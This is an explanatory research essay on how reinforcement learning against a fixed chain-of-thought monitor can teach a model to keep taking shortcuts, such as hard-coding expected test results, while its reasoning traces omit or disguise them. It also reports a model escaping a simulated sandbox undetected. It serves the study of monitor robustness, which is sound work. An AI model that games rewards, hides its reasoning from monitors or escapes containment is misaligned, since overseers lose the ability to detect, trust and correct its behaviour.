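# How Training Can Defeat a Fixed Chain-of-Thought Monitor, and What Would Make the Monitor Robust

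## Reasoning traces, monitors and the training reward

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Developers read these traces for signs of misbehaviour. There are too many for people to read them all, so most are read by a monitor, which is a classifier or a second language model that scores each output. Some researchers also use that score in training, so that the model loses reward when the monitor rates its output as suspicious. The model may then behave better, or it may keep misbehaving and change only its wording. A monitor whose parameters stay fixed throughout training cannot adapt to the new wording.

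### What a trace is good for

Traces matter most in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes this as training a model to "think out loud". If a user asks such a model to repair a program that fails its tests, the trace may contain several paragraphs about where the bug could be. It may also contain a plan to delete the failing test. Deleting the test would be a shortcut, meaning behaviour that earns the reward without doing the intended task.

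*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, gives two reasons to expect such plans to show up in writing. First, the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of steps of computation in a row before it must write something down, so a long enough line of reasoning has to pass through the text. Second, models tend to reason in writing even on tasks that do not require it. The second reason is weaker, because training can override this tendency.

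The practical case for monitoring reasoning traces is fairly strong. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors across 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Traces are still incomplete evidence. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for a safety team at Google DeepMind, accept that traces often don't reflect how the model reached its answer, but add that this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the answer does not depend on the trace.

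A monitor can fail even when the trace contains the evidence it needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) split a monitor's error into two parts in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. The "information gap" is the monitor's failure to work out from the trace what the model will do. The "elicitation error" is its failure to judge that behaviour correctly once it is known. They expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, which have little ability to hide meaning in coded language.

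### Watching, filtering and penalising

Monitors most often watch models that are already deployed. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this with its internal coding agents. After each session ends, the system reviews the agent's reasoning and tool use and sends suspicious cases to people, without changing the agent's parameters.

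A developer can also use a monitor to filter training data, by scoring the model's outputs and dropping or down-weighting the flagged ones before the next update. Or the developer can subtract the score from the reward as a penalty. In both cases, low-scoring outputs influence the next version of the model more than otherwise equal high-scoring ones. Training therefore selects for outputs that score low, whether or not they reflect honest behaviour.

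Monitoring traces does not by itself create such selection. But Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers use a monitor to find and patch flaws in their training environments, repeated patching could put some pressure on traces across training runs.

### How the reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of copying correct text. A program or another model assigns each output a reward, and an update makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, written π, because it defines a probability distribution over outputs for any prompt. Here an output includes the trace and the answer. The model before this training is π0.

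Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used way to do the update. The policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt (64 in the original work). Each output gets a reward r, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. When the reward is given only once, at the end, every token in the output receives the same advantage. So a penalty for a sentence in the trace also makes the code that follows it less likely, and a reward for passing tests also makes whatever the trace contained more likely.

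With a monitor in the loop the reward becomes

r = R − λψ

where R is the task reward, ψ is the monitor score between 0 and 1 (higher means more suspicious), and the penalty weight λ sets how much suspicion costs. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, train a coding model on exactly this reward, with R equal to 1 when the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise.

Take four invented answers to one coding prompt, with λ = 2:

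| Answer | What happened | R | ψ | R − 2ψ | Advantage | Advantage if λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | honest solution, passes | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| B | shortcut, passes | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +0.25 |
| C | shortcut, passes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 | +0.25 |
| D | honest attempt, fails | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.75 |

The average of R − 2ψ over the group is 0.1, and subtracting it gives the advantages. Without the penalty, training would encourage both shortcuts as much as the honest solution. The penalty makes the update push B down hard, but C, the shortcut that the monitor missed, now gets the largest upward push in the group, nearly three times what it would get without the penalty. Part of that increase comes from B, whose low reward lowers the average and so raises the advantages of the others. The "What happened" column is not used in the calculation, because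 the reward includes no behaviour label. Such a label records whether a shortcut occurred, and it is decided without using the monitor's score.

Because advantages are relative, a penalty applied equally to the whole group has no effect. Adding 0.5 to all four monitor scores, for example, leaves every advantage unchanged. The policy can learn only from differences in score between answers to the same prompt.

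The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that this biases training by giving extra weight to prompts on which almost every answer passes or almost every answer fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group split seven to one, whose small standard deviation inflates its advantages. Some later work drops the division, including *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). The division can also amplify noise in a monitor penalty. If four answers all pass and their monitor scores are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, the differences are probably noise, yet after the division the advantages run from about +1.3 to −1.3.

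Most set-ups include one more term, which keeps the policy near its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π0:

KL(π‖π0) = average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π0(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π favours outputs that π0 rarely produced. Training then maximises the average of R − λψ, minus β times this divergence. With β = 0.1, an output whose probability has risen from 1% to 50% contributes a divergence penalty of 0.1 × log 50, or about 0.39. Older methods subtract this penalty from the reward. GRPO puts it in the loss, which the update minimises, so the advantages in the table would not change. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04; Jiang and colleagues mostly used 0.1 and tried 0.0001. The divergence penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so it is the same for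 a move towards honest code as for an equally large move towards shortcuts.

### Counting a monitor's errors

Turning a score into a flag requires a threshold. A false negative is a shortcut that the monitor doesn't flag, and a false positive is a flag on an output without a shortcut. Recall is the share of shortcuts that the monitor flags.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, give figures that show how much these counts depend on the policy. They first trained a small model to pass the visible tests on simple Python problems while evading a trace monitor. They then trained it further, in more than one way, to write traces that carry more information about its answers. Tests that the model never saw supplied the behaviour labels. Their measured rates, restated as counts per 1,000 outputs of each type, are:

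| Policy | Shortcuts flagged | Shortcuts missed (false negatives) | Other outputs flagged (false positives) | Other outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade a monitor | 14 | 986 | 29 | 971 |
| Then trained for informative traces | 545 | 455 | 201 | 799 |
| The same, with a limit on how far answers may shift for a given trace | 374 | 626 | 39 | 961 |

The same frozen monitor produced all three rows. In the first, it flagged harmless outputs about twice as often as shortcuts, so a penalty based on its flags would have penalized harmless outputs more often than shortcuts. The second row has the highest recall, but the monitor also flagged one in five harmless outputs. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply a measure of recall by specificity, the share of negative cases that the monitor does not flag, so that a monitor cannot score well by flagging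 everything.

A monitor's usefulness also depends on how common shortcuts are. The best monitor of Jiang and colleagues, which combines the coding model's internal states with features of the finished files, detects 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%. In their data, only 0.9% of outputs contained shortcuts when the prompt did not invite them. If we round that to 1%, 10,000 outputs would include 100 with shortcuts. The monitor would flag 99 of those and 99 of the 9,900 others, so half of its flags would be wrong. Reviewers would waste time on these false positives in deployment, and training against the monitor would penalize honest work.

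A training penalty uses the raw score, so measures that depend on a threshold don't suit it well. The usual summary is therefore AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUC equals the chance that a random shortcut scores higher than a random honest output, with a tie counting as half. In the group of four above, pairing each shortcut (B and C) with each honest answer (A and D) gives four pairs. B outscores both honest answers, C scores below A, and C ties with D, so the AUC is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

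Jiang and colleagues compute AUC separately for each programming problem and then average. This suits GRPO, which computes advantages by comparing only answers to the same prompt. Their combined monitor reaches an AUC of 0.997 on problems held out of its training, measured on outputs collected before any penalty was applied. On-policy AUC is the same measure computed on shortcuts and honest outputs from the current policy, so it has to be measured again as the policy changes. AUC also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A monitor that gave every shortcut 0.51 and every honest output 0.50 would have a perfect AUC, but with λ = 2 it would change the reward gap between them by only 0.02.

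### Why developers freeze the monitor

A frozen monitor keeps the same parameters while the policy trains against its score. One reason to accept this is the time and compute it saves, mainly by avoiding the need to retrain and recheck the classifier. Running the monitor often adds little time. In the runs of Jiang and colleagues, it took 0.1 seconds of a training step that lasted about 107 seconds. A language model used as a judge takes more compute. Baldo and colleagues have to judge 512 outputs per step, and they give that job to a small model while a larger one works in the background.

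Stability is probably the better reason to keep the monitor fixed. If the monitor changes during a run, the same output can earn different rewards at steps 50 and 100, and a rise in average reward may come from the policy or from the monitor. Retraining can also damage a scorer by making it forget what it learned earlier. When *DeepSeekMath* retrained its reward model on new samples, it mixed in 10% of older data, a common guard against forgetting.

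The hardest constraint on updating a monitor is getting fresh labels for the policy's current behaviour. These labels cannot come from the monitor, because the shortcuts it missed would enter its training data as honest examples. Jiang and colleagues had a stronger language model judge 136,900 outputs one by one, with access to the tests and execution results. Their first, narrower screen had missed many failed shortcuts, and judging the doubtful groups in full added 8,413 positives. Labels from a policy in training can also be very unbalanced. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), which updates its scorer during training, had to reweight the data because easy prompts yield mostly correct answers. Similarly, if the penalty works and shortcuts become rare, a monitor will have few examples of them to learn from.

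Freezing the monitor creates a mismatch already known from reward models in general. Developers fit the scorer to outputs of the starting policy and then, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, apply it to a policy that moves further away as training goes on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) adds that two scorers with the same average error can push a policy in different directions, because their effect depends on which outputs they get wrong, and those outputs change as the policy changes.

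## What it means for a model to fool a monitor

For any output, let B be the behaviour, meaning what the model did, and let C be the text that the monitor reads. C may be the trace alone or the trace with the answer. If ψ(C) is the monitor score and t the threshold for a flag, an output fools the monitor when

B is a shortcut and ψ(C) < t

Fooling the monitor is the same event as a false negative. In the group of four answers above, with t = 0.5, the shortcut that scored 0.1 fools the monitor and the one that scored 0.9 does not. A text can fool the monitor without containing a false sentence.

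One such miss is not enough to support a claim about training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses the term "monitor evasion" for cases where a model learns to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy. Showing evasion requires a comparison over time and some reason to think that the penalty caused the change.

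The definition also depends on what counts as a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues label code by what it attempts, so a program that hard-codes the expected test results counts as a shortcut even if it fails one test. It would not count under a rule that requires a successful exploit. In their data, on problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits had an AUC of 0.13 to 0.65 for attempts, compared with 0.96 or more for detectors trained on attempts. Evaluators therefore have to define the behaviour label before asking whether the monitor missed anything.

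### Five ways for the average score to fall

When developers train against a monitor, they hope to see its average score fall. At least five changes in the policy can bring that about:

| Change in the policy | Shortcut rate | Average score | On-policy AUC | What separates it from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stops taking shortcuts | falls | falls | stays high, but becomes hard to measure | behaviour labels show fewer shortcuts, and honest work continues |
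| It takes shortcuts silently | stays high | falls | moves towards 0.5 if the monitor reads only the trace | stronger readers of the same trace also fail |
| It takes shortcuts in evasive wording | stays high | falls | falls, sometimes below 0.5 | a stronger or held-out monitor still finds them |
| It stops producing answers | falls | falls if empty answers score low | unreliable, as few shortcuts remain | honest answers disappear too |
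| Its style drifts | can go either way | may fall | falls | the same fall occurs in a run without the penalty |

Unlike the others, drift refers to the cause of the change. A policy can stop mentioning the shortcut, or start using wording that the monitor misreads, even if training rewards neither change, and the monitor misses the shortcut either way.

The average score cannot separate these cases, because it mixes how often shortcuts occur with how they score. If p is the shortcut rate, m₁ the average score of shortcuts and m₀ the average score of everything else, then

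average score = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Suppose half of the outputs are shortcuts at first, with m₁ = 0.8 and m₀ = 0.2, so the average score is 0.50. Three different changes would each lower that average to 0.23. The policy could take 90% fewer shortcuts, which lowers p to 0.05. It could take as many shortcuts as before while m₁ falls to 0.26. Or 90% of its outputs could become empty files that score 0.2, while the rest stay as they were. The empty files also lower the shortcut rate to 5%, the same as in the first case, but they leave honest attempts at only 5% of outputs, compared with 95% in the first case.

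Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found this ambiguity in real training runs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Python problems with one visible test each. The usual shortcut was to hard-code the test's expected result, which takes no working out, so they penalised the policy for settling on its final answer early in the trace. Three runs that differed only in their random seed all ended with an average monitor score between 0.014 and 0.019, but one had shortcuts in 16% of its outputs and the others in 88% and 94%.

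A version of the same score that needs less compute reversed the ranking. The run with 93% shortcuts averaged 0.020, while the two runs with 9% and 13% both averaged above 0.12. Zhou and Tao point out that their penalty made a near-zero score easy to reach because it only compared outputs for the same prompt. Three runs per monitor are enough to show that runs with many shortcuts and runs with few can get the same score, but not how often this happens.

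Another of their monitors gave scores close to zero from the first recorded step. It had passed its checks reading the model's internal states at the end of the code, but during training it read them at a different position, where the score hardly varied. Every run ended with shortcuts in at least 95% of outputs. By the definition above, nearly every output fooled this monitor, but the policy had not learned to evade it.

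### Measurements that separate them

Behaviour labels provide most of the information needed to tell whether a model is fooling a monitor, provided that they cover every output. Zhou and Tao sort outputs into honest passes, shortcuts, proper attempts that fail the visible test, and unusable outputs. A developer who reports only the share of shortcuts among passing answers will not notice a policy that has stopped answering. Failed attempts also need a closer look. In the three runs where shortcuts stayed less common, 42% to 56% of outputs failed the visible test. Zhou and Tao read 90 of these failures and judged 88 to be real attempts with bugs.

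Wong and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if its rate of correct answers falls below half the starting model's, and they regard this as a form of hacking the monitor. That makes sense when comparing penalties, since a useless model is also a failure. But an empty answer does not fool the monitor in the sense used here, because it contains no shortcut for the monitor to miss.

Old outputs are a poor substitute for new ones when measuring on-policy AUC. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) replayed 553 labelled responses through trained models, and the frozen monitors still flagged nearly all the shortcuts. As the paper cautions, this tests recognition of supplied text, and the trained models may now write something different.

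AUC also gets noisier when the penalty works, because there are fewer shortcuts to measure it on, and it is undefined once there are none. In one setting of Jiang and colleagues, AUC was 0.999 in the first 20 steps. Later in training they had only 36 shortcuts to measure it on, and the estimate was 0.94, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.00.

A monitor can stop working even when the shortcut rate is low. Wong and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, on outputs from earlier runs of the same task. Using the probe as a training penalty suppressed shortcuts, but in runs with new random seeds, the probe's score was 0.32 lower on the trained model's states than on the starting model's. The model had learned both to take fewer shortcuts and to evade the probe in the same run.

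If shortcuts remain common and the monitor's AUC falls, a second monitor can help determine whether the trace lacks evidence of the shortcuts or obscures it with evasive wording. If a stronger monitor finds the shortcuts in the same text, the first monitor missed evidence that was there. If no available monitor does better than chance, the trace probably contains no such evidence, although a better monitor could still find some.

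Some shortcuts leave no mark on the answer either. A model that picks the right option because of a leaked hint gives the same answer as one that worked it out. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, handle this by comparing answer rates with and without the cue:

R = (rate with cue − rate without cue) / rate with cue

If a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, R is two-thirds, so the hint influenced at least two-thirds of the hinted answers. If only 10% of the traces behind those answers mention the hint, most of the answers it influenced have traces that omit it. On a hard medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required a trace, and the traces almost never mentioned it. The method would work the same way for a forbidden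 hint, although using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is not misbehaviour. It measures a rate across many outputs and cannot identify which traces omitted the influence.

Separating drift from the effect of a penalty requires a control run with the same training but no penalty, scored by the same frozen monitor. In their paper on information theory, Anwar and colleagues found that monitor accuracy dropped sharply under the task reward alone, both on maths problems and when a model translated theorems into a formal language. Adding a monitor penalty made the drops worse. Without the control, the entire decline would have been attributed to the penalty.

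Other kinds of training pressure can have a similar effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model for shorter traces, with no monitor involved, and a judge's rating of how complete and readable the traces were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on one science benchmark. The title of *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) suggests that such training does not always have this effect.

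Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a small experiment from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Under pressure on the trace, the share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable control run without that pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so drift is an unlikely explanation.

Wong and colleagues made the same comparison for individual features of the text. One feature that was weakly correlated with misses by their language-model judge appeared in 5% of shortcuts without the monitor and 29% with it. Another was also weakly correlated with misses, but it appeared in 33% of shortcuts without the monitor and 26% with it, so only the first looks like a product of selection.

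### Hard cases

Suppose a coding model used to add a comment that named its shortcut, and after training it leaves the comment out but still hard-codes the expected results. This meets the definition of fooling the monitor, even though the model has only stopped volunteering information, because the behaviour is the same, the code still shows it, and the monitor's score has dropped below the threshold.

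Something close to this happened when Jiang and colleagues used a word-frequency classifier as the penalty. Its AUC on the policy's passing answers fell from 0.96 to 0.14, while a detector not used in the training flagged 96% of the shortcuts. An AUC of 0.14 is well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so shortcuts mostly scored lower than honest answers. This suggests selection but does not prove it. If the classifier had read only the comments, the same change would count as silence, because the comments would no longer contain any evidence.

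A harder case is a trace that reads like normal work but is followed by a wrong answer that earns the reward. In the maths task of Anwar and colleagues, any negative number received full reward. Some traces contained genuine-looking, correct steps, but the model then gave an answer that exploited this loophole. Their monitor received the prompt and the trace but not the answer. If the trace correctly works out 12 and the model answers −12, nothing that monitor receives reveals the shortcut, though a monitor that also received the answer could detect the mismatch.

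If the trace instead contains a faulty step that leads to −12, the evidence is in the text, but the step may be a genuine mistake rather than an attempt to exploit the loophole. The behaviour label in that experiment doesn't distinguish the two, because it counts every rewarded wrong answer as a shortcut. As with the leaked hint, comparing how often wrong negative answers occur with and without the loophole would give an estimate of how often the model exploits it, but wouldn't show whether it did so in a particular trace.

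The readability of such traces doesn't help much either. A judge model rated the maths traces at about 3.95 out of 4 for readability with or without the monitor penalty. It rated the traces trained under the penalty higher for completeness, 3.27 against 2.13, even though the monitor was less accurate on them.

### Fooling is relative to a monitor

A stronger monitor may flag a trace that fools a weaker one, and changing the threshold can also change the result. A claim that a model fools its monitor is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the monitor, the text it read and the threshold. Fu and colleagues account for this in their metric, which they compute for one version of the model and one evaluation monitor.

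Judges also can't always be ranked simply by strength. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy by the end of training, but letting a judge reason before scoring raised one judge's final accuracy and lowered another's.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) takes a different view and treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model, independent of what a given monitor can do. Its measurements still come from particular monitors, so they cannot fully establish that. There is a limited version of the idea that does hold, however. Anwar and colleagues define an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how likely each answer is after a given trace and judges every answer correctly. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and Y the behaviour label. If δ is the accuracy that the ideal monitor gains from reading the trace as well as the prompt, then

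0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the behaviour once the prompt is known. If it is zero even though the behaviour varies, no monitor can gain accuracy by reading the trace. Such complete silence is a property of the policy. Wording counts as evasive only relative to the monitor that missed it, because it leaves evidence that some other monitor could use.

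### Whether the model has to intend it

Under this definition, a model can fool a monitor without planning to. Many updates that each favour low-scoring shortcuts can produce a policy that reliably gets past the monitor without representing it internally. Zhou and Tao's policy never received the monitor's score or identity as input. Wong and colleagues' model wrote no reasoning, yet it learned to evade both probes and language-model judges. These results show that a model can evade a monitor without writing a plan, but they don't rule out that it represents the monitor internally.

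Evidence that a model intends to fool its monitor would mainly change what developers should expect it to do next. If selection alone produced the model's wording, that wording would probably be fitted to the monitor used in training and change only with more training. A model that reasons about its monitor might adapt to a new one after reading a description of it, or behave well only when it expects someone to check. Developers could test for this by keeping the model's parameters fixed and varying the information about monitoring in the prompt.

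Anwar and colleagues ran a related test that rewarded informative traces, using a reward the model could game. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps, in some runs with a prompt that explained how the grading worked. A judge model found deliberate attempts to exploit the grading in about 1% of outputs with the explanation and 0.1% without it. In one trace, the model wrote that a particular answer would score well on the grader's measure. Such a statement is fairly direct evidence of intent. The absence of such statements is much weaker evidence after training against a trace monitor, because the penalty would remove text that announces a plan to mislead.

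## Why optimisation finds the errors of a fixed classifier

The argument that training selects for the errors of a frozen monitor has five premises:

1. The monitor gives low scores to some texts that accompany shortcuts.
2. The policy can produce such a text together with a shortcut.
3. The combination earns more reward than honest work.
4. Training samples it often enough to reinforce it.
5. The monitor does not change in the meantime.

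If all five premises hold, training makes missed shortcuts more common, whether the chain of thought omits them or describes them evasively. If any premise fails, this argument no longer applies, although a monitor can still get worse through drift. The premises depend on the model and task, so the argument may apply to one training run but not another.

### Three possible outputs

Training maximises the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from π0, and this problem has an exact solution:

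π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula follows from rewriting the training objective as β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*. The solution multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

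Suppose that a policy can write only three outputs for some prompt, and that λ = 1:

| Output | π0 | R | ψ | R − ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.900 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Shortcut, plainly worded | 0.099 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Shortcut, rare wording | 0.001 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The 0.3 stands for partial credit, for example for code that passes three tests out of ten. These numbers are invented, and the formula gives the following results:

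| Setting | Honest | Plain shortcut | Rare wording | Average score | On-policy AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.112 | 0.995 |
| No penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.8% | 98% | 1.0% | 0.933 | 0.995 |
| λ = 1, β = 0.2 | 93% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 0.050 | 0.74 |
| λ = 1, β = 0.1 | 45% | 0.5% | 55% | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| λ = 1, β = 0.05 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 99.9% | 0.020 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, the plain shortcut becomes dominant. The penalty nearly eliminates it, but at β = 0.1 more than half of the outputs are still shortcuts, and almost all of these use wording that the monitor scores the same as honest work. Halving β makes the policy take the rare shortcut almost every time.

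At β = 0.2, by contrast, the penalty reduces shortcuts from 10% of outputs to under 7%, and honest work becomes slightly more common than before training. The same monitor can therefore improve a policy under light training pressure and ruin it under heavier pressure.

A shortcut ends up more common than honest work when

r(shortcut) − r(honest) > β · log( π0(honest) / π0(shortcut) )

The left side here is 0.7. The logarithm on the right is log 900, or about 6.8, so the rare wording overtakes honest work once β drops below about 0.103. Making a text ten times rarer in π0 adds only 2.3β to the right side, which at β = 0.1 is less than a quarter of a point of reward. Rarity protects much less than one might expect. (The rare wording and honest work have the same monitor score, so a larger λ would not change the comparison between them.)

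### Errors in a monitor that is almost always right

Even a very accurate monitor can have errors that training exploits. Jiang and colleagues' best monitor had an AUC of 0.997 on outputs collected before any penalty. The monitor in the example starts at nearly the same AUC, 0.995, and still fails. It misses only the one shortcut in a hundred that uses the rare wording, which is one output in a thousand. A test set with 200 shortcuts would contain about two of these, and missing them would barely change the test result.

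Because training moves the policy away from the texts in such a test set, the objection holds only if the monitor is right on every text that training could make common. High accuracy on the test set doesn't establish this. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 how demanding such a requirement is for rewards in general. If optimising a proxy can never lower the true reward, then, except in trivial cases, the proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

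Only some of a monitor's errors help training defeat it, though. A false positive takes reward away from honest work but doesn't help a shortcut escape detection. A missed shortcut matters only if the policy can reach it during training. A monitor with thousands of errors on text that no language model would write is therefore safer than one with a single error on ordinary prose.

### How well models control their traces

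The second premise seemed doubtful in early 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lower-case letters. Frontier models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Often a trace included a remark about breaking the instruction, followed by more violations.

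Models follow instructions about their answers more often than the same kind of instructions about their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time when told, for example, to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. An automated search found prompts that raised it further, but the gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction.

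Training could teach a model to leave out the evidence of a shortcut even if the model cannot leave out a word when asked. These tests measure control on request, but the second premise only requires the policy to produce a low-scoring text occasionally, by chance. Training then makes that text more likely. The lowest compliance rate that OpenAI measured, 0.1%, equals the starting probability of the rare wording in the example. The two figures measure different things, but they show that a model can be very bad at something on demand and still do it often enough for training to reinforce it. OpenAI warned in March that direct optimisation pressure on traces could make them harder to monitor even while control stayed low.

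Later evidence suggests that control itself is improving. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each increase models' control of their traces. In one of the March results, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter open model lost more than nine-tenths of its control during reinforcement learning on maths. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the March result comes from a single training run and the later study says only that such training can increase control. What the training rewards probably matters more than the amount of training.

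One of the researchers behind the March tests has suggested how training could make the second premise easier to satisfy. Commenting on a post by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, also titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, the researcher guessed that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had unusually high control over its traces because its developer had put optimisation pressure on them. Later Claude models, which the researcher supposed had been free of such pressure, had less control. If this hypothesis is right, penalising traces would build the ability that models use to evade a monitor.

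In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests explicitly instructed models to omit the content, and AISI has no figures on how common such omissions are in real use.

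The same institute measured how much models can do without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. A model that can work out more without writing has less need to put its plan for a shortcut into words, so this ability makes silent shortcuts easier. OpenAI's November study also treats it as a warning sign, and links it to better base models and some changes in architecture. Consistent with this, OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6 Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

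AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of runs. The result shows that a capable model can misbehave while leaving a record that looks harmless, but it supports the second premise only indirectly, because no one had trained the model against the monitor and the monitor did not read reasoning traces.

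The second premise is weakest for long tasks. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour takes a lot of reasoning. Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of writing something incriminating in every thousand words. It would then have only about a 21% chance of writing 30,000 words with nothing incriminating in them. Training would still favour the traces that contain nothing incriminating, and so could lower the 5%.

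### When honest work pays just as well

Training makes a shortcut more likely relative to an honest solution only if the shortcut gets a higher reward, and often it doesn't. When the policy can solve a task honestly, a correct solution gets full reward and a low monitor score, just as a shortcut in rare wording does. At the optimum, two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in π0, so whichever was more common stays more common.

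In the example, if the task reward is all or nothing and 30% of honest attempts pass, honest passes make up 27% of π0's outputs, compared with 0.1% for the rare wording. At λ = 1 and β = 0.1, honest passes make up 99.6% of the optimal policy's outputs and the rare wording makes up 0.4%. The monitor's blind spot is the same as before but does almost no harm.

The argument therefore applies mostly to tasks that the policy can seldom solve honestly. If only one in 10,000 outputs is an honest success, the rare wording starts out ten times as common as honest success and accounts for 87% of outputs at the optimum. Such tasks are hard to avoid. GRPO provides no learning signal on prompts where every answer passes, so developers have a reason to include problems near the limit of what the policy can do. Some of those problems will also be impossible by mistake, for example because a test is wrong,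 so only a shortcut can pass. A habit learned on those problems may spread to easier ones, since the same parameters produce the answers to both.

Whether a penalty on the trace works against the task reward also depends on what the penalty discourages. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* gives a framework for judging this from the reward on the trace and the reward on the output. In the good case, writing a high-scoring trace leads the model to compute the right answer, so both rewards strengthen reasoning that is useful and open. The researchers trained models on different pairs of rewards in two tasks, planting backdoors in code and keeping track of coin flips, and the framework correctly predicted the effect on monitorability. Developers can therefore use it to check the third premise before they start training.

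### Texts that training never samples

The formula for the optimum assumes that training can find every output, however rare. With β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, a low-scoring shortcut that π0 writes once in 44 million outputs would end up as common as the honest work in the example. But training can reinforce only the outputs it samples, and a run of 500 steps with 512 outputs each samples 256,000. At π0's rate, the chance that the shortcut appears even once among them is about 0.6%.

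The rare wording in the example, by contrast, has a probability of 0.1%, so it would appear about 256 times in a run of that length even if its probability never rose. When it does appear, training strongly reinforces it. In a group of 64 answers where the other 63 are honest, its advantage would be about +0.69, while each honest answer would get about −0.01.

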